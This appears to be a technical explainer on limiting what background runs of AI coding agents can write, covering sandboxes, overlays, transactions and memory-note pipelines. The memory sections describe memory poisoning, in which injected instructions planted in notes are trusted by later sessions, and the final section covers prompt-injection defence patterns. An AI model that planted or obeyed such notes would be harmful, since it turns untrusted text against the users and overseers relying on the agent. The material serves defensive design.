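To see what belongs in a run's write scope, imagine that the harness erases the run's whole conversation when the run ends. Anything that is still different afterwards is a write. Saving a file is the obvious case, but there are many others:

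- A shell command can install a package, change a file's permissions or delete a folder.
- A commit adds to a repository's history, and pushing it changes a server that other people use.
- A database statement can add or alter a row.
- A message reaches somebody's inbox.
- A web request can place an order or close an issue, although most requests only fetch a page.
- A program that the run started can keep going after the run ends.

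Some small writes have large effects later. For example, a run that can edit a git hook can cause commands to run later with the user's full permissions, because git runs these scripts automatically at moments such as a commit. Notes can also have delayed effects if later runs read them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 207 of them, an agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. Of these, 44% involved bad writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaked secrets. People mostly report dramatic failures, so the figures don't show how often agents go wrong. The harm reached outside the project folder in only 42% of the cases, so keeping every run inside its project would not have prevented the rest.

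Suppose a background run has to update a project's changelog, the file that lists what changed in each release. It reads the recent commits, adds three lines to CHANGELOG.md and runs the project's release script to check the format. Nothing in the run's context shows that the script also raises the version number in package.json, saves a setting in the user's home folder and posts an announcement to the team's chat. Of these four writes, the task required only the changelog edit.

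### Path checks in the harness

When the harness carries out file operations itself, it can check the path of each one. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a tool that lets a model keep notes between conversations, relies on this method. The model can only request an operation on a path that starts with /memories, and the developer's own application performs it. Before each operation, the application should:

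1. Decode the path, because an encoded sequence can stand for a parent-directory reference.
2. Resolve the path to its canonical form, which is the real location after following every link and every "..", the symbol for the folder above.
3. Compare this location with the permitted folder.
4. Perform the operation if the location is inside the folder, and otherwise return an error to the model.

The application has to resolve the path because its text can be misleading. "/memories/../CHANGELOG.md" starts with the permitted folder but leads out of it, and an ordinary-looking name inside the folder may be a link to a file elsewhere. A simple text comparison would also accept a folder named "/memories-old". Anthropic recommends using a programming language's built-in path functions, which can compare whole folder names. For a rename, the application has to check both the old and new paths.

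For the changelog run, the harness could permit edits only to CHANGELOG.md, so an attempt to change package.json with the editing tool would fail. But the release script writes files without going through the harness, so this path check would not apply to it. Zhong and colleagues list this gap, between the rules for file tools and what a shell can do, as a cause in 77 of their 290 reports. A path check is enough only if the run has no shell or similar general tool.

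### Separate git worktrees

A worktree is an extra working folder attached to the same git repository, usually with its own branch. If the changelog run works in one, its edits don't touch the files the user has open, so the run and the user don't accidentally edit the same file at once. The user can merge the branch to accept the work or delete the branch to discard it.

A worktree alone does not stop a run from writing wherever the user can. The release script would still change the home folder and post the announcement.

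Worktrees also share one repository. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, when a sandboxed run works in a linked worktree, Claude Code lets its commands write to the main repository's .git folder, where git keeps the history. The run needs this access to commit. The sandbox still blocks changes to the folder's hooks and configuration file, but a mistaken git command could damage the repository's other branches, which are also stored there.

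### Copy-on-write overlays

An overlay shows a run the real files but stores its changes somewhere else. Zhong and colleagues built one called YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the whole disk. The changelog task would go like this:

1. The run opens CHANGELOG.md for editing. The overlay copies the file to a private store and records that this path now leads to the copy.
2. The run adds its three lines, which changes only the copy.
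3. The run reads CHANGELOG.md again to check its work. The overlay finds the path in its record and returns the copy. When the run reads README.md, which has no entry in the record, the overlay returns the real file.
4. The release script changes package.json, and the overlay stores that change in the same way.
5. The user looks through the changes and accepts or discards them. Accepting puts the stored files in place of the real ones, and discarding deletes the store. The agent can do neither.

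YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can return to the state before the release script ran and keep its three lines.

An overlay covers only files, so it would not stop the announcement. It also doesn't stop a run from reading a password and sending it somewhere. YoloFS therefore asks the user before a command accesses the home folder and denies access if nobody answers in time, which suits background runs. The answer can also become a lasting rule for that path, applying to any later command.

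### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox makes the operating system check every file operation by a command and any program it starts. The same restrictions apply however the command is worded, and they still apply to a program that outlives the run.

The default mode in OpenAI's Codex lets commands write to the workspace, but the agent has to ask for approval to edit files elsewhere. Network access is also off in this mode unless the user turns it on. The release script could therefore change package.json, but it couldn't save its setting in the home folder or post its announcement.

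*Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026), an independent article, shows a simplified version of the sandbox rules that Codex generates on macOS. They allow writes to the project but not to its .git folder, so the run could edit the changelog but would need approval to commit the change. This may help in a background run, because the user can look at the edit before it enters the history.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, commands can write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Anthropic notes that the sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. A builder who wants to limit all of a run's writes therefore has to restrict the file tools and MCP servers as well.

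A sandbox doesn't distinguish between good and bad writes inside its boundary. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleanup command that deletes far more files than it should. The sandbox would allow every deletion because all the files are in the permitted folder.

### Throwaway containers and virtual machines

A container or virtual machine can hold the whole agent, so the boundary also covers the file tools and MCP servers that Claude Code's sandbox leaves out. A virtual machine is a stronger boundary because it runs its own kernel, while a container shares the host's, but it usually takes longer to start.

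A run in a throwaway container starts with a copy of the project. When the run ends, the harness copies out the result, stops any program still running, and deletes everything else. For the changelog task, the harness could copy out only CHANGELOG.md. The new version number and the setting in the home folder would be deleted with the container.

This works only if the container holds a copy. Many setups give the container direct access to the real project folder. Anthropic warns that a run with write access to that folder can still change the code, and that a run with network access can still leak anything it can read.

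### Credentials that can only read

None of the local mechanisms can control what a run does to an outside service it is allowed to contact. The service itself can block writes if the run's password or access token permits only reading, like the read-only database account described earlier. With a read-only token for the code-hosting site, the changelog run could list the merged changes but not push a commit.

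This is the strongest limit for the service concerned, because a mistake on the user's machine can't weaken it. But it protects only that service and, as with the database account, fails if the run can use a credential with more permissions. Anthropic states in its June 2026 documentation that, by default, sandboxed commands can read files that hold login keys. Claude Code has a setting that lets the user list credential files and environment variables to hide from these commands.

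### The changelog task under each mechanism

Suppose the harness uses one mechanism at a time, and the run has a shell in every case. The four writes would turn out as follows:

| Mechanism | CHANGELOG.md | package.json | Home folder | Announcement |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Path check that permits one file | Changes | Changes | Changes | Goes out |
| Worktree | Copy changes | Copy changes | Changes | Goes out |
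| Overlay on the whole disk | Copy changes | Copy changes | Copy changes | Goes out |
| Sandbox with a writable project and no network | Changes | Changes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Container with a copied project and no network | Copy changes | Copy changes | Copy changes | Blocked |
| Read-only credential for the chat service | Changes | Changes | Changes | Chat service refuses |

The task needs a real change to the first file and nothing else, and no row gives exactly that. The container comes closest, if the harness then copies out that file. The path check would also work if the run had no shell, because the run couldn't start the release script. Without a shell, the run would also lose the format check, but the harness could run that itself.

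### Preventing a write and undoing it

A sandbox prevents a write outside its boundary. Undo reverses a write after it happens, which works only if somebody notices the mistake and the system has kept the earlier state. Both conditions often fail. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that recorded its reaction. Among the cases where they could tell whether the harm was reversible, 31% were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved a permanent loss.

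Records of earlier file states are often incomplete. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs each edit made by its file tools, along with the file's previous content. This log misses changes made by shell commands. For example, installing a JavaScript package can rewrite the file that lists exact package versions. OpenDev therefore keeps a second, hidden git repository and saves a snapshot there at every step that changes files.

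Git also has gaps. Chen and colleagues scripted five agent failures, reversed each with several methods and checked whether the work could continue. Their system, Cordon, keeps a run's changes separate until the task ends.

| Method | Median number of leftover differences | Checks passed |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

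Returning to the last commit doesn't always restore the folder. `git restore` and `git reset` left behind new files that git didn't track. Adding `git clean` removed most of these, but it couldn't undo an agent's change to a file's permissions. The researchers chose the failures themselves, so the pass rates don't predict how often git would fail in practice.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent could use undo without help. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, 11 routine commands with hidden destructive effects, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 cases and asked the user in the remaining one. With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage in 8 cases. It accepted the damage as normal in the other 3, including one where a deployment script deleted the source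 folder after copying it. The overlay still held these changes back, so the user could reject them.

The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. In a large project, the list after a build might contain thousands of files, and the agent could easily miss one bad deletion.

Undo doesn't work for effects that have left the machine. *Parallax* (2026) proposes a system that saves the state of a file or database before any destructive action, but acknowledges that sent emails and calls to other companies' services may be impossible to reverse. It recommends that a person approve these first. Nobody can take back leaked data such as a customer list, although the owner of a leaked password can replace it.

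### Compensating for effects and holding them back

Databases group changes into transactions, which take effect either completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole agent task. The system makes the task's effects final only if the required conditions hold at the end. Otherwise, it rolls them back or compensates for them with a second action that offsets the first, such as cancelling a hotel booking.

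*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems of this kind. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while it plans a workflow and carries them out in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS keeps a stack of its agents' actions, which a separate undo agent can reverse.

A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and no second action compensates for an email that gave away private data. The system therefore has to hold such an email back until it knows that the rest of the task has worked. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, divide effects into three main classes:

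| Class | Example | When it happens | If the task fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Reversible | Refundable booking | At once | Atomix runs a compensating action |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | When the task succeeds | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | When the task succeeds | Atomix never sends it |

In one example, an agent using Atomix books a flight, a hotel and a car, and then emails a confirmation. It makes the bookings immediately and receives real confirmations, but for the email it receives only a notice that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and deletes the queued email. The drawback of delaying messages is that a run can't use the reply to a message that hasn't been sent.

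Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on customer-service tasks for an online shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as the tool doing its job but never returning an answer. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leftovers or duplicate actions, while six alternatives completed from zero to two each. But a simpler method, returning to a checkpoint and replaying from there, completed 16, so recovery alone isn't a reason to prefer Atomix.

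A separate test showed the difference from checkpoints more clearly, because returning to a checkpoint can't recall an email. Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. This result depended on a developer labelling the email tool as irreversible. With a reversible label, Atomix would have let the emails go out immediately.

Chen and colleagues' Cordon also tracks where a message's contents came from. In one example, an agent reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a chat message. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the summary may no longer contain the key in its original form. Cordon records that the message derives from the logs and checks this record before releasing the message.

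A Cordon transaction T can become final only if three conditions hold:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The transaction must satisfy the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. The outside effects (E) must still be pending, and the system must be able to restore the files that the run wrote (W) or deleted (D).

The researchers tested 45 workflows, one for each combination of nine existing kinds of defence and five kinds of risk. An ordinary agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. The existing defences stopped 14 in advance, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45, but it probably had rules for all five risks, since the researchers designed both the system and the workflows. This result shows that checking a whole task can catch problems that single-call checks miss, but it is little evidence of how Cordon would handle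 risks that nobody anticipated.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism. Even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems.

### Blocked commands and repeated work

Limits on writing often block legitimate work. Installing a package usually requires network access and may write to a cache in the home folder, so it can fail in a sandbox that permits neither. Zhong and colleagues identify poorly fitted sandboxes as a cause in 41 of their reports. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, while others were too loose and let agents damage files inside the boundary.

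Zhong and colleagues counted tool calls on 112 small file tasks, such as copying or deleting one file. Codex averaged 1.4 calls per task inside the project and 2.1 on files outside it, because it often tried a command in the sandbox, failed, and ran it again outside with the user's approval. Claude Code, run without a sandbox, averaged 1.0 and 1.1. The two harnesses used different models, so the difference between Codex's two averages is better evidence of the sandbox's effect. A background run that often has to retry commands will reach its turn limit sooner.

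A background run may also have nobody to approve the second attempt. In the Claude Code mode that denies calls instead of prompting, the harness does not run the command outside the sandbox, so a run can fail at an installation that the user could have approved with one click. Installing packages before the run starts helps. If a tool needs to write to one more folder, Anthropic recommends allowing that folder rather than letting the tool run outside the sandbox.

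An overlay can avoid many of these interruptions, because the user doesn't have to approve each change before it happens. On the same 112 tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. Its success rate was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without. Codex also needed the user 0.4 times per task.

### Setup time, speed and merge conflicts

The slowdown from an overlay depends heavily on its design. Zhong and colleagues measured how fast each of three overlays could write to a one-gigabyte file that it had already copied:

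| Overlay | Reduction in write speed |
| :- | -: |
| YoloFS | 1–2% |
| OverlayFS, part of Linux | 12–15% |
| BranchFS, a research system | 84–85% |

Another test used a realistic job, in which a developer repeatedly edited and rebuilt the Linux kernel. YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary file system, except for 3.5 extra seconds to accept more than 100,000 changed files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS. BranchFS added over two minutes to a 20-second build and then failed because of a bug.

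Cordon makes a temporary copy of the working folder for each command, so the time to start a command is proportional to the folder's size. To save time, it leaves some folders out of its snapshots, such as the one that holds installed JavaScript packages, so it presumably doesn't track changes there. A new git worktree is quicker to make than a full copy but contains only the files that git tracks, so a run may have to reinstall the project's packages before it can execute tests.

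Holding effects back also takes time. Chen and colleagues' 45 workflows averaged 25.6 seconds with an ordinary agent and 31.4 seconds with Cordon when somebody approved every risky effect. When Cordon rejected the risky effects, the average fell to 23.6 seconds, mainly because some runs ended early, a saving that would not apply to harmless work. On samples from two standard benchmarks, the success rate was 87.5% without Cordon and 90% with it on the first, and 100% with or without it on the second.

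Changes made in isolated copies eventually have to be merged. If five runs in separate worktrees each add a line at the top of CHANGELOG.md, the first merges cleanly and the other four will probably conflict. With an overlay, conflicts can be harder to see. If the user edits the real file while the run works on its copy, accepting the copy could erase the user's edit unless the system checks for it. YoloFS leaves conflicts between concurrent agents to other tools.

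Atomix handles the problem by controlling the order in which runs finish. It numbers the transactions and tracks, for each file or record r, how far earlier work has progressed. A transaction with number e can finish only when

frontier(r) ≥ e

for everything that it read or changed. Suppose that transactions 7 and 8 both read the changelog in order to add a line. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7. Once 7 has changed the file, the version that 8 read is out of date, so Atomix cancels 8 and it has to start again from the new version. No line disappears, but the second run does its work twice.

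A project can avoid most of these conflicts by having each run save its entry as a new file in a folder of pending changes. A program then combines these files into the changelog at release time. The project can limit each run's write access to that folder, and the runs no longer edit the same lines.

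## The three limits together in a run that writes memory notes

After Claude Code's agent replies, a fork runs in the background, goes over the recent messages and saves anything worth keeping for later sessions. Its details are public because Claude Code's source code leaked in spring 2026. *Cross-Session Memory*, an analysis of version 2.1.88, reports that the fork is limited to 5 turns, a few tools and one folder it can write to.

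The June 2026 version of Anthropic's manual page *How Claude remembers your project* describes Claude writing notes to the same folder while it works, but doesn't mention a separate run. The account of the fork therefore relies on the leaked version, and Anthropic may have changed the fork since.

### From a reply to a saved note

Suppose a programmer is working on a payment service and tells the agent never to use a fake database in the tests. The agent rewrites the tests and replies. The next stage, called extraction, goes like this:

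1. The harness checks whether the main run has written any notes since the last extraction. If it has, the harness skips this extraction and marks the messages as processed.
2. Otherwise, the harness starts a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. The user can keep typing.
3. In its first turn, the fork reads every note it might update, using several tool calls in parallel.
4. In its second turn, it makes all its changes in parallel. Here it saves a note about test databases and adds a line to MEMORY.md, the index of the notes.
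5. When the next session starts, Claude Code loads the index into the agent's context, up to 200 lines or 25 KB. The agent opens the individual notes only when it needs them.

Updating a note takes at least two turns because the editing tool accepts only files that the run has already read. The five-turn limit leaves three turns for problems such as a failed edit. The limit applies to each run separately, and by default an extraction run can follow every reply, so a session with 40 replies could use up to 200 extraction turns. Each turn can include any number of edits.

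The fork can read and search files anywhere, run read-only shell commands, and edit files inside the memory folder. The harness blocks all other calls, including those to MCP tools. Because the shell is read-only, the fork can't use it to get around the path check on edits, as long as the harness correctly identifies which commands only read.

The write scope also depends on the setting for the memory folder's location. Version 2.1.88 ignored this setting if it came from a project's shared settings file, because a malicious repository could have used it to redirect the fork's writes. According to Anthropic's later manual, Claude Code accepts a location from that file once the user marks the project folder as trusted.

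Skipping extraction when the main run has written notes keeps two runs from editing the same file, but it can lose information. If the programmer asks the agent to remember the rule about databases and also mentions a deadline, the main run may save only the rule, and extraction then never examines the message with the deadline.

### Why the fork keeps tools it can't use

The fork's request to the model still lists every tool the parent run has, because a shorter list would lose the prompt cache. A prompt cache stores the model's processing of the start of a request. If a later request starts with exactly the same content, the provider can reuse that work and charge less for it. Tool definitions come near the start, so removing one forces the model to process the whole conversation again.

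Like the tool list, the effort setting affects whether the provider can reuse its earlier work. The leaked code reportedly records a change that gave a fork a lower effort setting than its parent run, after which the cache hit rate fell from 92.7% to 61%. If that rate is a share of input tokens and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the cost of the input rose to about 2.7 times its previous level. This is a single figure from one company, and it doesn't measure the effect of changing the tool list.

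The harness refuses calls instead of hiding tools because it can check permissions on the user's machine after the model responds, without changing the request. However, the fork may waste one of its five turns on a refused call. In the source snapshot that Barbaste and colleagues examined, the harness also refuses any background fork's call that would normally prompt the user, so the user doesn't have to answer questions about a run they aren't following.

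However, the cache doesn't explain why extraction has to use a fork at all. Suppose a conversation has 100,000 tokens, and the newest messages account for 5,000 of them. A fresh run could receive just those messages, plus 3,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions. With a 90% discount for cached text, and leaving out whatever the run itself adds, two turns would cost the equivalent of this many full-price tokens:

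| Design | First turn | Second turn | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Fork with the parent run's tool list | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Fork with a shorter tool list | 100,000 | 10,000 | 110,000 |
| Fresh run with only the newest messages | 8,000 | 800 | 8,800 |

The fresh run costs the least in this example, and the builder can make its tool list as short as they like. But it might misinterpret a message such as "do it the way we agreed earlier". The fork would also cost less in a short conversation.

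*agent-code-lib*, a library for building agents, goes further and gives the extraction model no tools. The model returns each note as a line of structured data, and an ordinary program writes the files. The harness therefore has no tool calls to refuse, and the run needs only one model response. The program still has to check the file names, because the model chooses them. The model also sees only short previews of existing notes, so it has less information than Claude Code's fork when it updates one.

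### Merging notes once a day

Extracting notes after every reply tends to produce duplicates and leave outdated ones in place. The leaked code therefore includes a second background run, Auto-Dream, which consolidates the notes. By default, it starts only if at least 24 hours have passed since the last consolidation and the user has had at least five other sessions in that time. A lock file prevents two processes from consolidating at once.

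The run reads the existing notes, searches the records of past sessions for new information, merges and corrects notes, and shortens the index. In *Does Claude Code Need Sleep*, a blog post about Auto-Dream, a user reports that the feature was off in their copy and that Anthropic controlled it remotely, so the defaults may describe a feature many users didn't have.

Consolidation and extraction follow the same permission rules, but only consolidation needs broad read access, because it searches old sessions. The extraction prompt forbids investigating anything outside the conversation. A builder could therefore limit extraction to reading the memory folder without losing the cache, since the harness checks permissions itself.

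The turn limit seems weaker for consolidation. The code printed in *Cross-Session Memory* starts the run without a maximum number of turns, although a default could apply elsewhere. A user can stop the run from the list of background tasks. The harness then resets the time of the last consolidation so that a later session can try again, but *Cross-Session Memory* doesn't describe a step that restores notes the run had already changed. The run also isn't part of the session history, which makes it harder to tell why a note changed.

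Anthropic's service for hosted agents handles this better. Its consolidation process writes a new memory store and leaves the old one unchanged, as Anthropic's *Dreams* explains. The user can review the new store and discard it, much as with the file overlays described earlier.

### Codex's slower pipeline

Codex starts from the same idea but waits much longer before writing. By default, a conversation must be idle for six hours before it qualifies (*Codex CLI Memories*, 2026). This wait avoids summarising unfinished work, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Each time Codex starts, it considers up to 16 conversations, none more than 30 days old. The feature is off by default.

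Codex separates extraction from consolidation more strictly than Claude Code does. According to Barbaste and colleagues, a model first extracts notes from each conversation into a database, and the system removes secrets. A sub-agent then merges the notes into files. The sub-agent runs in a sandbox without network access, can write only locally and can't ask for approval. A git baseline shows it what has changed since the last consolidation.

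Users can choose separate models for extraction and consolidation. A run that uses a different model from its parent can't reuse the parent's prompt cache, so there is less reason to copy the parent's tool list. Memory notes are also delayed, so a lesson from the morning may not reach a new session that afternoon.

### How a bad note reaches later runs

The memory folder contains only text, and the extraction fork can't change code or send email. But the fork's notes go into the context of later runs that can do both. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or harmful note into the folder. *Claude Managed Agents*, an independent guide to Anthropic's hosted service, warns that an injected instruction could enter a memory store and that later sessions would treat it as trusted. The instruction could then affect sessions that never read the web page or file it came from.

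The fork's broad read access also creates a risk of leaks. The fork could copy a password from a file into a note, and a later run with web access could send it out, even if neither run could both read the file and reach the web. Lampson's rule against memory is meant to prevent this kind of leak.

A wrong note can do harm even without an attacker. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. An agent had to select the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. A note from an earlier task mentioned selecting an "adult and baby elephant", although the earlier agent had selected only the adult. Following this note, the agent tried to select an "adult adult elephant". The simulation returned a message that no such thing existed, and the agent retried 16 times until it ran out of steps.

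How far a bad note spreads in Claude Code depends on where it is stored. A line near the top of the index reaches every session in the project, while a separate note matters only if an agent opens it. All worktrees of a repository share one memory folder, so a run whose code changes are isolated in its own worktree can still influence runs in the others. Event names in version 2.1.91 suggest that colleagues can also share notes and that the system filters out secrets, though such a filter wouldn't catch a false statement about how to run the tests.

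A mistake may last several sessions before consolidation corrects it. Suppose a user runs one session at a time, and extraction saves a wrong line to the index during the first session after a consolidation. The line would load into the next five sessions before Auto-Dream could start again, because the current session doesn't count towards the required five.

Turning memory off would avoid all this, but it can make agents much less useful. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites a test in which task completion fell from over 80% to about 45% when researchers replaced an active memory with a long context. But storing more notes doesn't necessarily help. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Ye and colleagues measured a success rate of 30.8% without memory and 30.6% with Mem0, an existing memory system that had accumulated about 119,000 tokens of notes.

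### Whether to check a note before saving it

The extraction prompt forbids the fork to spend turns verifying what it saves. The main argument for this rule is that it saves compute. The fork already has the whole conversation, including any files the main run read, and usually needs only two turns. If checking took two more, it would double the length of a typical run, and the fork can run after every reply. Reading more files would also expose the fork to more text that might contain injected instructions.

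The rule does let some errors through. Suppose the main run concludes that the tests need a local server, when they actually failed because of a typo. Opening the test configuration might reveal the mistake, but a fork that can't read that file will save the false conclusion, and later runs may start the server every time.

Some errors, however, can be caught without reading code. The note about the elephants misdescribed its own source, so comparing it with the record of the earlier task would have exposed the error. A fork has the conversation in its context and could make that comparison without any tool calls. Reading code also can't confirm whether the user prefers a certain style or asked the agent never to use a fake database. For notes about preferences, the useful check is whether the user stated the preference or the agent read it somewhere.

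A reasonable compromise is for the fork to check the code only when it is about to save something that the code could disprove. Anthropic notes that Claude doesn't save something in every session, so only some runs would need the extra turns. The five-turn limit leaves room for one or two checks.

The leaked design instead leaves this work to consolidation, where the model is instructed to correct old notes that turn out to be wrong. This takes far less work than checking after every reply, and it can catch notes that were true when the fork saved them but have since become outdated. But errors can affect sessions that run before the next consolidation, and nothing gets corrected if consolidation is off.

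### Recording where notes came from

Someone who finds a bad note needs to know what else came from the same source. The notes in Claude Code 2.1.88 have fields for a name, a description and a type, but none for the conversation they came from. For Anthropic's hosted service, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session produced each memory, and a way for developers to return to an earlier version.

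A session is still a broad source, because it may contain instructions from the user, files from the project and text from a stranger's web page. If the log records only which session each note came from, the developer has to delete all the notes from that session or read the conversation to work out the source of each one. Recording which message or tool result supports each note would help more, because a harness could then treat a preference from the user differently from one that appeared only on a web page.

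Codex filters by source more coarsely. A setting can exclude every conversation that used web search, MCP tools or other outside context from memory generation. *Codex CLI Memories* lists this setting as off by default. Turning it on closes an obvious route for poisoned notes, but it also excludes what the user said in those conversations. Text written by strangers can still get in through ordinary files in a downloaded repository.

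Builders can also restrict who can write. Anthropic's hosted service lets an organisation make a shared store read-only while each user has a separate store that agents can change. A bad note about one user's project then can't enter the shared store directly. Runs that read a note should also keep their own limits. Anthropic states that Claude treats memory as context, not as enforced configuration, so a note can't by itself grant a tool or override a rule the harness enforces.

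### Probation and user review

A new note could go into a probation store and stay out of ordinary runs until it passes a check. The check might be the user's approval, or a later conversation in which the user repeats the instruction. Repetition alone is weak evidence, because text planted in a file the agent reads every day would also repeat. Probation also delays useful notes, so it suits instructions that affect risky actions better than formatting preferences.

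Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, has something close to this. Barbaste and colleagues describe a background sub-agent that reads finished sessions and puts proposed changes in an inbox, where the user decides whether to apply them. The inbox was the only such review step in the eleven harnesses. But the main agent can also edit its memory files with the ordinary editing tools, so the inbox doesn't cover every change.

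Review works only if people read the notes, and they are more likely to do so if the notes are short. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, limits its two memory files to 3,575 characters in total, or roughly 600 words, which a person could read in a few minutes. By contrast, Claude Code's index alone can add 25 KB to each session. Hermes also scans memory writes for patterns typical of prompt injection.

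A drawback of the limit in Hermes is that the agent must leave out or shorten many details. A scanner may also miss a harmful note that looks like an ordinary fact. For example, "Use the production server for tests" contains no suspicious wording, and only someone who knows the project would recognise the danger.

### Rewriting only part of the memory

Auto-Dreamer, the system that Ye and colleagues built, limits consolidation to a chosen region of the memory. If B is the full set of notes, R the region and S its replacement, the new memory is

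B* = (B \ R) ∪ S.

The region contains the notes written since the last consolidation and any older notes that agents have used since then. The consolidation run can read these notes and the records of the tasks they came from. It writes a new set of notes that replaces the old ones in active memory, rather than editing them in place. All other notes stay as they are, so one bad consolidation can't damage the whole store.

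Ye and colleagues trained the run on how well agents performed with the new notes. They also measured the effect of removing some notes at random:

r(S) = U(S) − E[U(S′)]

Here U is the agent's average score and S′ is the set of notes with some removed. The value of r is positive if removing notes lowers the score, which means they were useful, and negative if removing them raises it. Removing a duplicate barely changes the score, so this part of the reward discourages duplicates.

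The main experiments started with an empty memory that grew as the agents worked. The first two columns cover the simulated science and household tasks, and the third covers WebArena, a set of tasks on websites:

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| None | 28.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |
| Best existing system | 34.1% | 58.4% | 52.0% |
| Region rewriting without training | 31.4% | 59.2% | 46.6% |
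| Region rewriting with training | 41.1% | 60.2% | 52.3% |

The improvement over the best existing system was large only on ScienceWorld, the environment used for training. Rewriting without training cut the memory there from about 61,700 tokens to 5,700, but most of the gain in success came from training. A builder who only prompts a model to rewrite notes may therefore get a shorter memory without the same improvement in the agent's work.

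On ScienceWorld, consolidating the notes every 10 sessions worked better than consolidating them after every session or every 20. One session provides little evidence about what will be useful elsewhere, while a large region can be too much for the run to process within its turn limit.

Rewriting can also remove details that matter. In one ALFWorld task, the trained system had replaced notes about where objects were with general advice on examining objects under a lamp. The agent searched the wrong desk and failed, but it succeeded with the untrained version's notes. Du describes a more dangerous possibility, in which repeated summaries drop a rare instruction never to call a production database directly. *Cross-Session Memory* advises users to keep instructions that mustn't change in CLAUDE.md, a file that people write themselves. The ban on calling the database directly also belongs in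 the harness's permission rules, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

These experiments are better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about poisoning, because they included no attacker. A planted note that affects only one rare task might not lower the average score. Merging can also spread the influence of a bad note. In Auto-Dreamer, new notes most often cited five old ones. If 2% of old notes were bad and the run chose five at random, a new note would have about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98^5) of having at least one bad source. The run might still detect the conflict and leave out the bad claim, and it can use the links to the original records to check.

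## Designs for sub-agents with one narrow task

Builders also use background runs for recurring jobs other than writing memory notes, such as searching code or reading text from strangers, and they tend to arrive at the same few designs.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs with a common principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees of this kind, so each of their designs gives up the ability to do arbitrary tasks. The table combines several of them with designs from coding agents:

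| Design | Task | Limits | What it returns | How it fails |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read-only explorer | Search a codebase | Tools that only read | A summary | Misses something or misreports it |
| Single-file editor | Change one file | Can write only to that file | The changed file | Leaves other files inconsistent with it |
| Proposer | Suggest a change | Cannot write | A request in a fixed format | Requests a wrong change that the rules permit |
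| Quarantined reader | Extract facts from untrusted text | No tools | A value or a label | Returns a false value |
| One run per document | Judge many documents | No tools, and only one document | One answer per document | Misses links between documents |
| Planner and executor | Carry out several steps | Steps fixed before reading outside text | The results of the steps | Follows a plan that doesn't fit, or passes on corrupted data |
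| Coordinator | Divide up a large task | Can start only named sub-agents | A combined result | Passes a bad report to a more powerful sub-agent |

### Read-only explorers

Claude Code's built-in Explore sub-agent searches a codebase with read-only tools. The parent run sets how thorough the search is, and the files Explore opens stay out of the parent run's context. To save time and tokens, Explore starts without the project's CLAUDE.md files, which contain standing instructions.

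An explorer can't damage the code directly, but a wrong summary can lead the parent run to do so. Suppose the parent run uses an explorer to check whether anything still uses a function. The explorer searches for the function's name, misses a configuration file that builds the name from two parts, and reports that nothing uses it. The parent run then deletes the function. Asking for file paths and line numbers makes the explorer's findings easier to check. It doesn't help to catch what the explorer missed, but a list of the searches it ran would.

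Explore does not receive the instructions in CLAUDE.md. If that file tells agents to ignore a folder of third-party code, Explore will search the folder unless the parent run repeats the rule. Anthropic recommends that the delegation request restate any rule the sub-agent needs.

### Editors of a single file

A single-file editor receives a description of the change and one path it can write to. In Claude Code, a sub-agent's author could enforce the path limit by giving it no shell access and having a script check the path of each edit, much like the script that checks the database sub-agent's commands.

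Limiting an editor sub-agent to one file, with no way to run tests, works well for self-contained changes, such as correcting a calculation inside a function, but badly for changes that affect other files. If the editor adds a required argument to a function, existing calls in other files break, and the editor can neither fix them nor run the tests that would reveal the problem. The harness can run the tests afterwards and send any failures to the parent run.

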